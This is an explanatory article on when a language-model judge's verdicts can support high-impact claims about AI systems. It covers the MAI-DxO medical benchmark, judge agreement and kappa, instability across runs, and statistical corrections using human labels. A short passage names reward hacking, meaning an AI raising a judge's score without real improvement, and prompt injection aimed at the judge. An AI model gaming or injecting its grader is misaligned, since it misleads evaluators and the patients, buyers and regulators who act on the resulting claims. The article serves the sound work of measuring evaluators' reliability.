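# When a language model's verdict is enough evidence for a high-impact claim, and when it is not

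## How a model judge produces the number behind a claim

A model judge is a language model that grades the output of another AI system, a practice also called "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograding". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science joins nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice*, describes automatically graded tests, often with a language model as the grader, as "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities. When a company reports that its system gives sound medical answers or refuses dangerous requests, the percentage it announces may well come from counting a second model's verdicts. Whether that percentage is good enough to act on depends on how the evaluators arrived at it and what happens if it is wrong.

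The candidate system is the system under test, and the judge is a model together with its prompt and settings. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tried 37 language models with five types of judge prompt and counted each model-prompt pair as a separate judge. Their prompts contained an instruction, the criteria for judgment, the required output format and a slot for the candidate's answer. Each judge had to return one of two verdicts, such as harmful or not harmful, with an explanation.

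### One evaluation from start to finish

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of a medical evaluation at Microsoft. The tasks are 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The candidate system, a diagnostic tool called MAI-DxO, starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man hospitalized in Argentina with fever and respiratory failure. It then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model with access to the case file supplies the findings, and if the file has no result for a test, that model makes up one that fits the case. MAI-DxO then gives a final diagnosis in free text.

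The diagnosis then goes to the judge, OpenAI's model o3. The team used a language model because one doctor may write "bacterial endocarditis" where another writes "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus", and both would treat the patient in the same way. A program that only compares text would miss this. The judge received the case file, the proposed diagnosis, the published diagnosis as a reference, and a rubric, which is a written list of scoring criteria. Physicians wrote the rubric as a five-point scale. A diagnosis earns 5 if it is clinically identical to the reference or more specific, and 4 if the core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly off. It earns 3 if it contains a major error that would alter the patient's work-up or prognosis. The entry for 1 includes the warning that "following this diagnosis would likely lead to harmful care".

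The judge's verdict is a number from 1 to 5. The team counted a diagnosis as correct if it scored 4 or higher, because treatment would then stay largely the same, and published the percentage of correct cases as the accuracy. MAI-DxO running on o3 reached 80% accuracy, or 85.5% in its most accurate configuration, while generalist physicians averaged 20%. Physicians on the team regraded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five.

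Several of these steps could have been done differently. The cut-off of 4 gives a near miss and a dangerous error the same score of zero, but a cut-off of 3 would have counted diagnoses with a major error as correct. The same model, o3, was also used both as the judge and to run the candidate system.

Reports of the number include few of these details. In October 2026 Microsoft published results from the benchmark in the journal *Science*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) put the figure in its title and added that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study was still to come. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, described the result as "more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases".

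### Scores, comparisons and criteria

Judges work in three main formats. In the simplest, the judge reads one answer and returns a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt, in which the judge is told to give its reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. This format takes one request per answer, but such a prompt doesn't define what a 7 means. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) warned that absolute scores are likely to change more than comparison results when the judge model changes.

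In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to one question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The published figure is a win rate. Ranking can be easier than scoring, for people as well as models. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, reports a study in which attorneys' pairwise judgments recovered the true order of quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred, so some benchmarks instead compare every system with one fixed set of answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes such a test, with 500 hard prompts and GPT-4 as the judge. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to run both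 orders and count a win only if the two verdicts agreed. There is no such remedy for another limit: a win rate doesn't show whether the winning answer is correct, since the better of two wrong diagnoses still wins.

The third format splits the judgment into many small ones. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in search results, on medical questions. It took its criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Of the 41,180 criteria, a median of 12 per overview, 28,962 described content that the answer should include and 12,218 content that it should avoid. GPT-4.1 judged each criterion in a separate request. A program can then combine such verdicts into a score, often with weights. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that awarding points against fixed criteria differs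 from comparing answers, and that the difference matters for the known biases of pairwise judges, which are sensitive to order and tend to favour long answers and their own. A reader can also see which criteria an answer failed, but an error that the rubric's writers did not foresee may not lower the score.

All three formats work with or without a reference answer, a correct solution placed in the judge's prompt, but including one can greatly reduce errors. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, which made 20 judgments. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when it reasoned step by step first, and in 3 when it was given a reference solution. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem on its own but was misled by the wrong answers it was judging. The sample is small and the model is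 old, and current models are far stronger at mathematics. Outside mathematics, *SurveyEval* (2025) used a human-written survey as the reference when judging machine-written academic surveys, on the ground that scoring by rubric alone is often too lenient about argument and evidence.

Giving a judge a reference has its own drawback when experts disagree. *SoK* describes a study of Thai bar-exam answers in which 22 of 26 reference-based judges gave scores that matched or came close to the examiners' majority reading of the grading rules. None reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible.

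### Why evaluators turned to model judges

A letter, a diagnosis or a piece of advice is harder for a program to grade than a multiple-choice test, because many different texts would be acceptable. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference, which misses most of what a reader cares about. People can grade these texts, but slowly. A physician who spent one minute on each of the 41,180 criteria for Google's overviews would need about 686 hours, or 17 working weeks, and would have to start again for the next version of the system.

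Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of model judges in 2023 and found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. Besides rating chatbots, model judges now score benchmarks in medicine and law. In safety testing, Biskupski and Kleber used them to look for harmful advice, exposed personal information and successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Developers also use judges in training. *Open Rubric System* (2026), for example, turns rubric verdicts into the reward from which a model learns.

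The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who automate may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily instead of what they set out to measure.

### What the judge's errors do to the figure

A judge can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one, and evaluators need to count these two mistakes separately. To see why, suppose a candidate system gives 100 answers, of which 60 are truly correct and 40 are wrong.

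| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Truly wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, here 8 of 40, or 20%, and always equals one minus the specificity.

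The published figure would be 62%, which is close to the true 60% only by luck, because the 8 false passes and the 6 false fails nearly cancel. If the same judge, with the same error rates, graded a weaker system that gets only 20 answers right, it would pass 18 of those and 16 of the 80 wrong ones. The published figure would then be 34% for a system that is right 20% of the time, and nearly half of the passed answers would be wrong.

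In a safety test "correct" usually means harmless, so a false pass is a harmful answer that the judge lets through.

### Which claims are high-impact

An error of fourteen points may not matter much. An engineer who uses the score to choose between two drafts of a prompt can try the other draft tomorrow. A high-impact claim is one that others will act on at real cost if it is wrong. Three things decide whether a claim belongs in this class:

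- who acts on it, and in particular whether they are people outside the team who cannot inspect the evaluation for themselves, such as patients, buyers or regulators
- what a false pass costs them
- whether anyone can undo the error once it comes to light.

Whether a claim is high-impact depends on how its number is used rather than on the number itself, because some uses lead to harm that cannot be undone. A hospital can cancel its contract for a diagnostic tool but cannot take back a missed cancer, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. The engineer's 34% becomes a high-impact claim when somebody puts it in a sales brochure.

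False fails also do harm, for instance when an overly strict judge keeps a useful medical tool off the market. But false passes are the main risk to people who rely on a claim of safety or competence, and a single agreement rate does not show how many of those there are.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Some of a judge's error is random, so the same answer may get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. These fluctuations cancel over many answers, which is why a larger test gives a steadier figure. Systematic error pushes scores in one direction and does not cancel. For the weaker system above, the standard error of the 34% score, a measure of chance variation, is nearly five percentage points with 100 answers and about half a point with 10,000. The larger test reduces the chance variation around 34% but does not bring the score closer to the true figure of 20%.

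In *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical language models, Gemma-4-31B graded more leniently than GPT-4.1 on the HealthBench criteria written for individual conversations. The team therefore compared models only under the same grader and did not compare its scores with published ones. Using one grader keeps leniency from distorting the ranking if the grader is equally lenient toward every system, but it does not establish how good any system is.

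The two sorts of error are not always easy to tell apart. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat the judge as a measuring instrument and check how consistent it is when they add typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to its prompt. The effects of such edits might look like noise across many prompts, but an evaluator who uses only one wording carries any shift it causes into every score.

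Four failures deserve particular attention because they can push many verdicts in the same direction. Prompt injection is text inside the judged material that acts as an instruction to the judge. Shared-model bias is when the judge and the candidate, or several judges, make the same errors because they share base models, training data or methods. Judge drift is when the same answers get different scores because the judge has changed. Reward hacking raises the judge's score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

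Evaluators differ on what should back a high-impact claim. Some accept a model judge after checking its verdicts against those of people on a representative sample. Others keep the judge but use human-labelled items to estimate its error rates and correct the published figure. Some prefer to combine the verdicts of several different models, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed. Others require an objective oracle, which is a check whose verdict comes from a fixed procedure or an observed fact, such as a proof checker, a test run or a measured outcome.

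## The case for a model judge checked against people

Evaluators who hold this view compare a judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of answers. If the verdicts agree well enough, the evaluators let the judge score the rest. People also disagree with each other. Two physicians may grade the same answer differently, so a score already depends on which physician gave it. The evaluators therefore argue that if a model judge agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another, replacing a physician with the judge should lose little.

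The judge is also much cheaper than a physician, so a team can afford to score every answer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens, or word fragments. If checking each of the 41,180 criteria for Google's AI Overviews took a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the input would cost between about $12 and $412, compared with 17 working weeks of a physician's time.

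### The evidence from 2023

The original evidence for model judges comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. The team defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen graders give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the first part of the questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the team showed them its judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

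The 85% is an average over easy and hard comparisons. Agreement was about 70% when the two models were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was far better. If a developer claims that a new model is slightly better than the last one, the relevant figure is about 70%.

More recent judges do about as well. Norman and colleagues tested 21 of them, including models released in early 2026, on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. Excluding ties, the judges agreed with the human verdict between 79% and 85% of the time. Models improved greatly in those three years, but the best figure was the same as GPT-4's in 2023. This is probably because people disagree with each other, which limits how often any judge can agree with them.

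### How 90% agreement can mislead

Raw agreement is a poor measure when most answers pass. Suppose people grade 100 answers, pass 90 and fail 10. A judge that passed everything without reading it would agree with them on 90 answers. Now suppose a second judge reads the answers and gives these verdicts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| People fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |
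| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

This judge also agrees with people on 90 answers, 86 passes and 4 fails. Cohen's kappa is a measure that takes account of the agreement two graders would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90, and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. Both would then pass an answer with probability 0.90 × 0.92 and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.08, so p_e is 0.836. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is what the judge that passes everything gets.

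Kappa distinguishes the two judges, which raw agreement could not do, but it doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. The judge in the table passes six of the ten bad answers, a false-positive rate of 60%. A reader could not work out that rate from either the 90% agreement or the kappa of 0.39.

### Twenty-one judges after correction for chance

Norman and colleagues applied kappa to their 21 judges, from nine providers, on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments in total. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The third, *JudgeBench*, tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built it from 350 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o, in which one answer is right and the other contains a subtle error. They took the labels from answer keys and code tests because crowd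 workers short of time may favour the longer or more plausible answer when a question is hard, so agreement with those workers would be a poor guide to correctness.

The table gives results for five of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 |
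| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 |

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70 if there were two equally likely verdicts, but its kappa was 0.511. The agreement rate leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them, so part of the gap probably comes from the judges' difficulty with ties.

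The change in ranking matters more for anyone choosing a judge. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. An evaluator relying on MT-Bench would have ranked it just above GPT-5.4, but on JudgeBench it picked the correct answer in only about two thirds of pairs, where guessing would get half. MT-Bench also shows little improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4's kappa on JudgeBench is nearly twice GPT-4o's.

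The best judges have also improved considerably on JudgeBench. In the original *JudgeBench* tests, a GPT-4o judge scored 56.57% under a stricter rule that counted a verdict as wrong if it changed with the order of the answers. The two best judges of early 2026 scored about 96%, even though Norman and colleagues had switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in several models. A strong current judge can therefore be very accurate on questions with a definite answer, but evaluators need a test like this to identify the accurate judges.

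### A matched human baseline

The argument for this view depends on the judge doing as well as a person, and studies often make that comparison unfairly. They usually combine several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and compare the judge's agreement with that label to the agreement between individual people. This gives the judge an easier target than the people have, because a median of six ratings is steadier than any single rating, as individual errors and quirks partly cancel.

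He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, gave people the same kind of target by comparing each rater in turn with the median of the others. They did this for three existing benchmarks: 1,163 code summaries, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes explaining a change) and 124 code samples rated for readability. The measure of agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and also suits ordered scales and more than two raters.

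Against the matched target, people scored higher overall than the model judges on all three benchmarks, though the difference on readability could be due to chance. On readability, the judge Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the pooled label, which was higher than the 0.23 people had with each other but lower than the 0.40 they had against the matched target. On how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, matching the target raised people's score from 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4. Newer models did not close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the older judges in at most four of nine comparisons.

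Model judges sometimes appeared to beat people on the items that people disputed most. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 for content coverage, while the human figure was close to zero. When He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place, that person had a similar lead. The apparent advantage can come from how the items were selected. If items count as contested because certain raters disagreed on them, those raters will necessarily show low agreement on those items.

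The results on undisputed items are harder to reconcile with the case for the judge. Where all three raters gave a code summary the same score for content, the three newest models still reached only 0.52 to 0.68, and human disagreement cannot explain those errors.

None of this refutes the 2023 result. Zheng et al. compared GPT-4 with individual people, so pooling labels did not raise their 85% agreement rate. He et al. also compared their judge with individual people, and people again agreed better with each other than with the judge, except on readability, where the result was again too close to call. The two studies probably differ because one involved choosing the better of two chatbot answers and the other involved rating code summaries for qualities such as conciseness. A result for one task does not carry over to the other.

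### When more than one label is reasonable

Some disagreement comes from the question raters are asked. A comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and a rater who sees both readings must still tick "yes" or "no". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects which model is chosen as the judge.

Suppose that 30 of 100 comments can be read as either toxic or harmless, and that people call them harmless when they have to choose. Judge A also sees both readings but calls these comments toxic when it has to choose. Judge B sees only the harmless reading. If both judges match people on the other 70 comments, A agrees with people on 70% of the comments and B on 100%. But a moderator who wants to hide anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs A. If people and judges could have marked every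 label they found reasonable, A would have matched people on all 100 comments and B on only 70.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh, but Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. They also proved that forced answers are not enough to determine which sets of labels raters would accept, unless the instructions specify how to resolve unclear cases. They modelled these sets from existing forced answers under a range of assumptions rather than collecting them from people, so the 30% shows how large the effect can be, and it may be smaller on other tasks.

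The problem is easy to fix if evaluators think of it early. They can add a "maybe" option with a clear rule for its use, or let raters mark every label that applies. For data already collected by forced choice, Guerdan and colleagues found that rating about 100 items both ways was enough to recover most of the loss.

### Edits that should and should not change a score

Agreement on a fixed sample is also weak evidence of how a judge will handle answers that look different. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software built by RAND, an American research organisation, to test this by editing answers and having the judge score them again. The score should stay the same when an edit keeps the meaning, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing the answer or making it longer with the same content. It should change if the edit alters the meaning, for instance by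 rewriting a compliant answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric. The software also resubmits unedited answers to check whether the judge gives them the same score.

Dev and colleagues tested four judges on student essays scored from 1 to 6 and on two sets of yes-or-no safety judgments, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows how often they gave the expected score, averaged across the four judges.

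| Test | Student essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changes (three kinds) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Meaning reversed | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that no judge was reliable throughout and that changes to layout generally did more harm than paraphrasing. The second conclusion needs some care, because a judge that had misgraded the original answer could miss the expected score even if the edit made no difference. On the essays, the judges did about as badly on unedited copies as on new layouts. The FORTRESS result for reversed meaning is more worrying, because being right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than chance. Most benchmarks had only about ten answers, so a single answer can move a judge's result by about ten points.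 The figures are too rough to rank these four judges, but they are a reason to run such tests on one's own judge.

A further test used records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. The team edited 16 records to add a violation and 16 to make them comply. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the violations and wrongly flagged one compliant record. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two and wrongly flagged four. Both judges were right on 26 of the 32 records, but relying on Claude Opus 4.5 would have let through more than twice as many violations.

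### The same judge, asked again

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same input. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. The rate was about 5% or less on half of the tasks, but it exceeded 20% on more than a quarter of them and reached 56% on one. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run result.

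These figures are high, but the test was deliberately hard. The two answers in each pair were nearly equal in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and the judges ran at their default temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so some of the flips may reflect a preference for one position.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge's verdicts more consistent, but some still change between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four newer judges ten times each at that setting. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts overall, and about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at all. Its ranking of ten models hardly changed, because most flips cancelled out over hundreds of questions,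 although adjacent models in the middle sometimes swapped places. The two Claude Sonnet judges produced less stable rankings, with the top three or top five changing in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Run-to-run noise matters most when a decision rests on a single verdict, as when one failed test blocks a release. Repeating the run reduces the noise, but a consistent judge can still be biased. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but the share of wins it gave to answers shown in one position differed from an even split by 19 percentage points.

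### What the check must show for a high-impact claim

To support a high-impact claim with this kind of check, an evaluator needs human labels on items the claim covers. Llama 3.3 70B had high agreement with people on chatbot preferences but missed a third of the correct answers on JudgeBench, so a published benchmark score cannot replace a test on, for example, the diagnoses a hospital's system produces. The labelers must also be able to tell a correct answer from one that is only plausible.

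The evaluator must then report the errors that matter for the claim, usually wrong answers that the judge passed. Microsoft's physicians agreed with the judge on 107 of the 112 diagnoses they regraded, or 96%. How reassuring this is depends on how many of the 112 diagnoses were wrong and how many of the wrong ones the judge had passed.

The check needs more expert labels than it first appears, because only wrong answers provide evidence about false passes. Suppose experts label 100 answers at random and find 10 wrong ones, and the judge also marked all 10 as wrong. At 95% confidence, the judge could still pass up to 26% of wrong answers. To lower that limit to 5%, it would have to catch 59 wrong answers out of 59. If one answer in ten is wrong, experts would need to label about 590 answers to find that many. Evaluators can save labour by writing wrong answers themselves, but a judge may catch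 invented errors more easily than those the candidate system makes. If the judge does miss some wrong answers, evaluators can use the experts' labels to estimate its error rates and correct the published score.

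## The case for correcting a judge with human labels

Epidemiologists often estimate how common a disease is using a test that makes mistakes. If they know how often the test misses sick people and flags healthy ones, they can calculate the share of people who are ill from the share who test positive. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for this in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges.

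Evaluators who take this approach measure the judge's errors and remove their effect from the published figure. With this correction, the judge doesn't have to agree with people as often as people agree with each other, and it can even be rather inaccurate.

### Deriving the corrected pass rate

If θ is the true share of correct answers, the observed pass rate p is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

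Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% passed 34% of the answers from a system that was right 20% of the time. The formula recovers the true figure: (0.34 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20.

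This judge's raw scores are too high for weak systems, whose many wrong answers produce many false passes, and too low for strong ones. False passes and false failures cancel out for a system that is right two thirds of the time. A system that is right 90% of the time would get a raw score of 83%, and its lead over a system that is right 20% of the time would appear to be 49 points instead of 70.

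Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate, in which case the verdicts contain no information about θ. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator.

### A margin of error with two parts

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which people have labelled and the judge has also scored. The corrected rate is therefore uncertain for two reasons: the test set is a sample, and so is the calibration set. Lee and colleagues combine the two in one variance:

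variance of θ ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of test answers, q₀ is the specificity, q₁ is the sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set.

Suppose the judge scores 10,000 answers from the weak system, and the calibration set has 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. An evaluator who ignored the calibration set's uncertainty would report 20% plus or minus 1.3 points, but the full formula gives a margin of 9.2 points. Even if the judge scored a million more answers, the margin would stay above nine points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

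Most of the margin of error comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, since the system gives mostly wrong answers. Splitting the same 200 labels into 168 wrong answers and 32 correct ones would reduce the margin to 7.6 points. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot, with about ten answers of each kind, to work out the best split. Finding the wrong answers is difficult, because if evaluators look for them among the answers the judge failed, they will mostly find errors the judge can catch and will overestimate its specificity.

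Lee and colleagues also treat the human labels as the truth and assume that people have already settled any disagreements. If the labels are wrong, the formula corrects the score towards the wrong figure.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. For the weak system it might go like this:

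1. People label a random sample of 200 of the system's answers and pass 24%.
2. The judge scores the same 200 answers and passes 37%.
3. The judge scores all 10,000 answers and passes 34%.
4. The judge's pass rate was three points higher on the sample than on the full set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many good answers. The evaluator therefore lowers the human figure of 24% by part of that difference.

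The estimate is the human pass rate plus λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample), where λ sets how much the judge counts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a refined version, PPI++, which chooses λ to minimize the variance. In this example λ is about 0.5, so the estimate is 22.5%. If the judge is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate is just the human pass rate. The correction formula has no such fallback, because it divides by J.

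If people label 200 of the weak system's own answers, chosen at random, the methods give these margins at 95% confidence:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human pass rate alone | ±5.5 points |
| Correction formula | ±7.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 points |

The correction formula does worse here than using no judge at all. It uses the 200 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not for the direct evidence that people passed 24% of the answers. Its practical advantage is that the labels can come from an earlier evaluation of a different system, whereas prediction-powered inference needs labels on a random sample of the answers under test. The formula works even if the calibration set has a different mix of correct and wrong answers, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets.

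### When two systems share one correction

Reusing a calibration set saves a lot of expert time, so a developer may want to measure the judge once and apply the same correction to every new model. Suppose a judge passes 70% of system A's answers and 66% of system B's. Its sensitivity is 0.9 for both, and the developer has measured a specificity of 0.7 on B's answers. If that also holds for A, the corrected rates are

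A: (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.60 = 66.7%

B: (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 60.0%

But A's mistakes may be more persuasive than B's. If the judge's specificity on A's answers is only 0.55, A's true rate is (0.70 + 0.55 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.55 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.45, or 55.6%, and B is the better system.

Applying the same correction to both systems could not have revealed this. When the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, here 4 points divided by 0.6. Dividing by a J between 0 and 1 widens the gap without changing the ranking.

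Fiedler found a real reversal in May 2026. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and its answer key served as the ground truth. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler calibrated on a third of the questions and tested on the rest. In the shared condition, the correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma a new one with no budget for labelling.

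On the biology questions Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of that lead were as follows:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

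The raw scores already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction more than doubled the error, from 17.5 points to 37.8, while giving an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. The judge's specificity was low for both models, at 35% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen. Its sensitivity differed more, as it passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Some of the correct answers it failed may have been reached by poor reasoning, since the judge graded the reasoning and the answer key covered only the chosen option.

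Separate corrections removed the false confidence, but J for Gemma was only 0.09 and the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right with the same number of labels as the shared correction, but its interval missed the true value. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced a similar overestimate from the same labelled questions, so an unlucky split between calibration and test questions may partly explain the overestimates.

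Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A large difference is a good reason to reject a shared correction, but a small one doesn't make the correction safe. On the mathematics questions, the measured difference in J was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were nearly tied.

Leaving the scores uncorrected is no safer. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers when only 33% were correct, while PPI++ estimated 37%. These models are small and the judging task is hard, and a better judge would magnify errors less. But an evaluator has to label some of a new system's answers to know that a judge is better on them. Changing the judge requires no new human labels, because the new judge can score the old calibration answers. An anchor set serves the same purpose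 when a provider updates a judge.

### Disagreement sets

Expert time is scarce, so evaluators may want to spend it where verdicts conflict. They run several model judges on the same answers, or compare one judge with existing labels, and collect the items where the verdicts differ. Experts then label those items without seeing any of the earlier verdicts, so that a judge's confident explanation can't sway them.

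When people review only the items on which judges disagree, they correct those items but learn little about the rest. Suppose three model judges score 1,000 items and disagree on 150. People review those 150 and find that the majority verdict is wrong on 60. If the evaluator stops there, the test appears to be free of errors. But if a random check of the other 850 shows that 5% of the agreed verdicts are also wrong, about 42 errors remain, and the human review has corrected fewer than 60% of the mistakes.

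The evaluator must therefore sample the agreed items too, and weight each group's error rate by its share of the test. The majority is wrong on 40% of the disputed items, which make up 15% of the test, and on 5% of the agreed items, so its overall error rate is 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 5%, or about 10%. Without the weights, a sample of 150 disputed and 100 agreed items would give 65 errors in 250, or 26%, because disputed items make up 60% of the sample.

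The check also needs a reasonably large sample. If it finds five errors in 100 agreed items, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, or 14 to 96 undetected errors among the 850 agreed items. The rate depends on how often judges make the same mistake, which is also the central question for panels.

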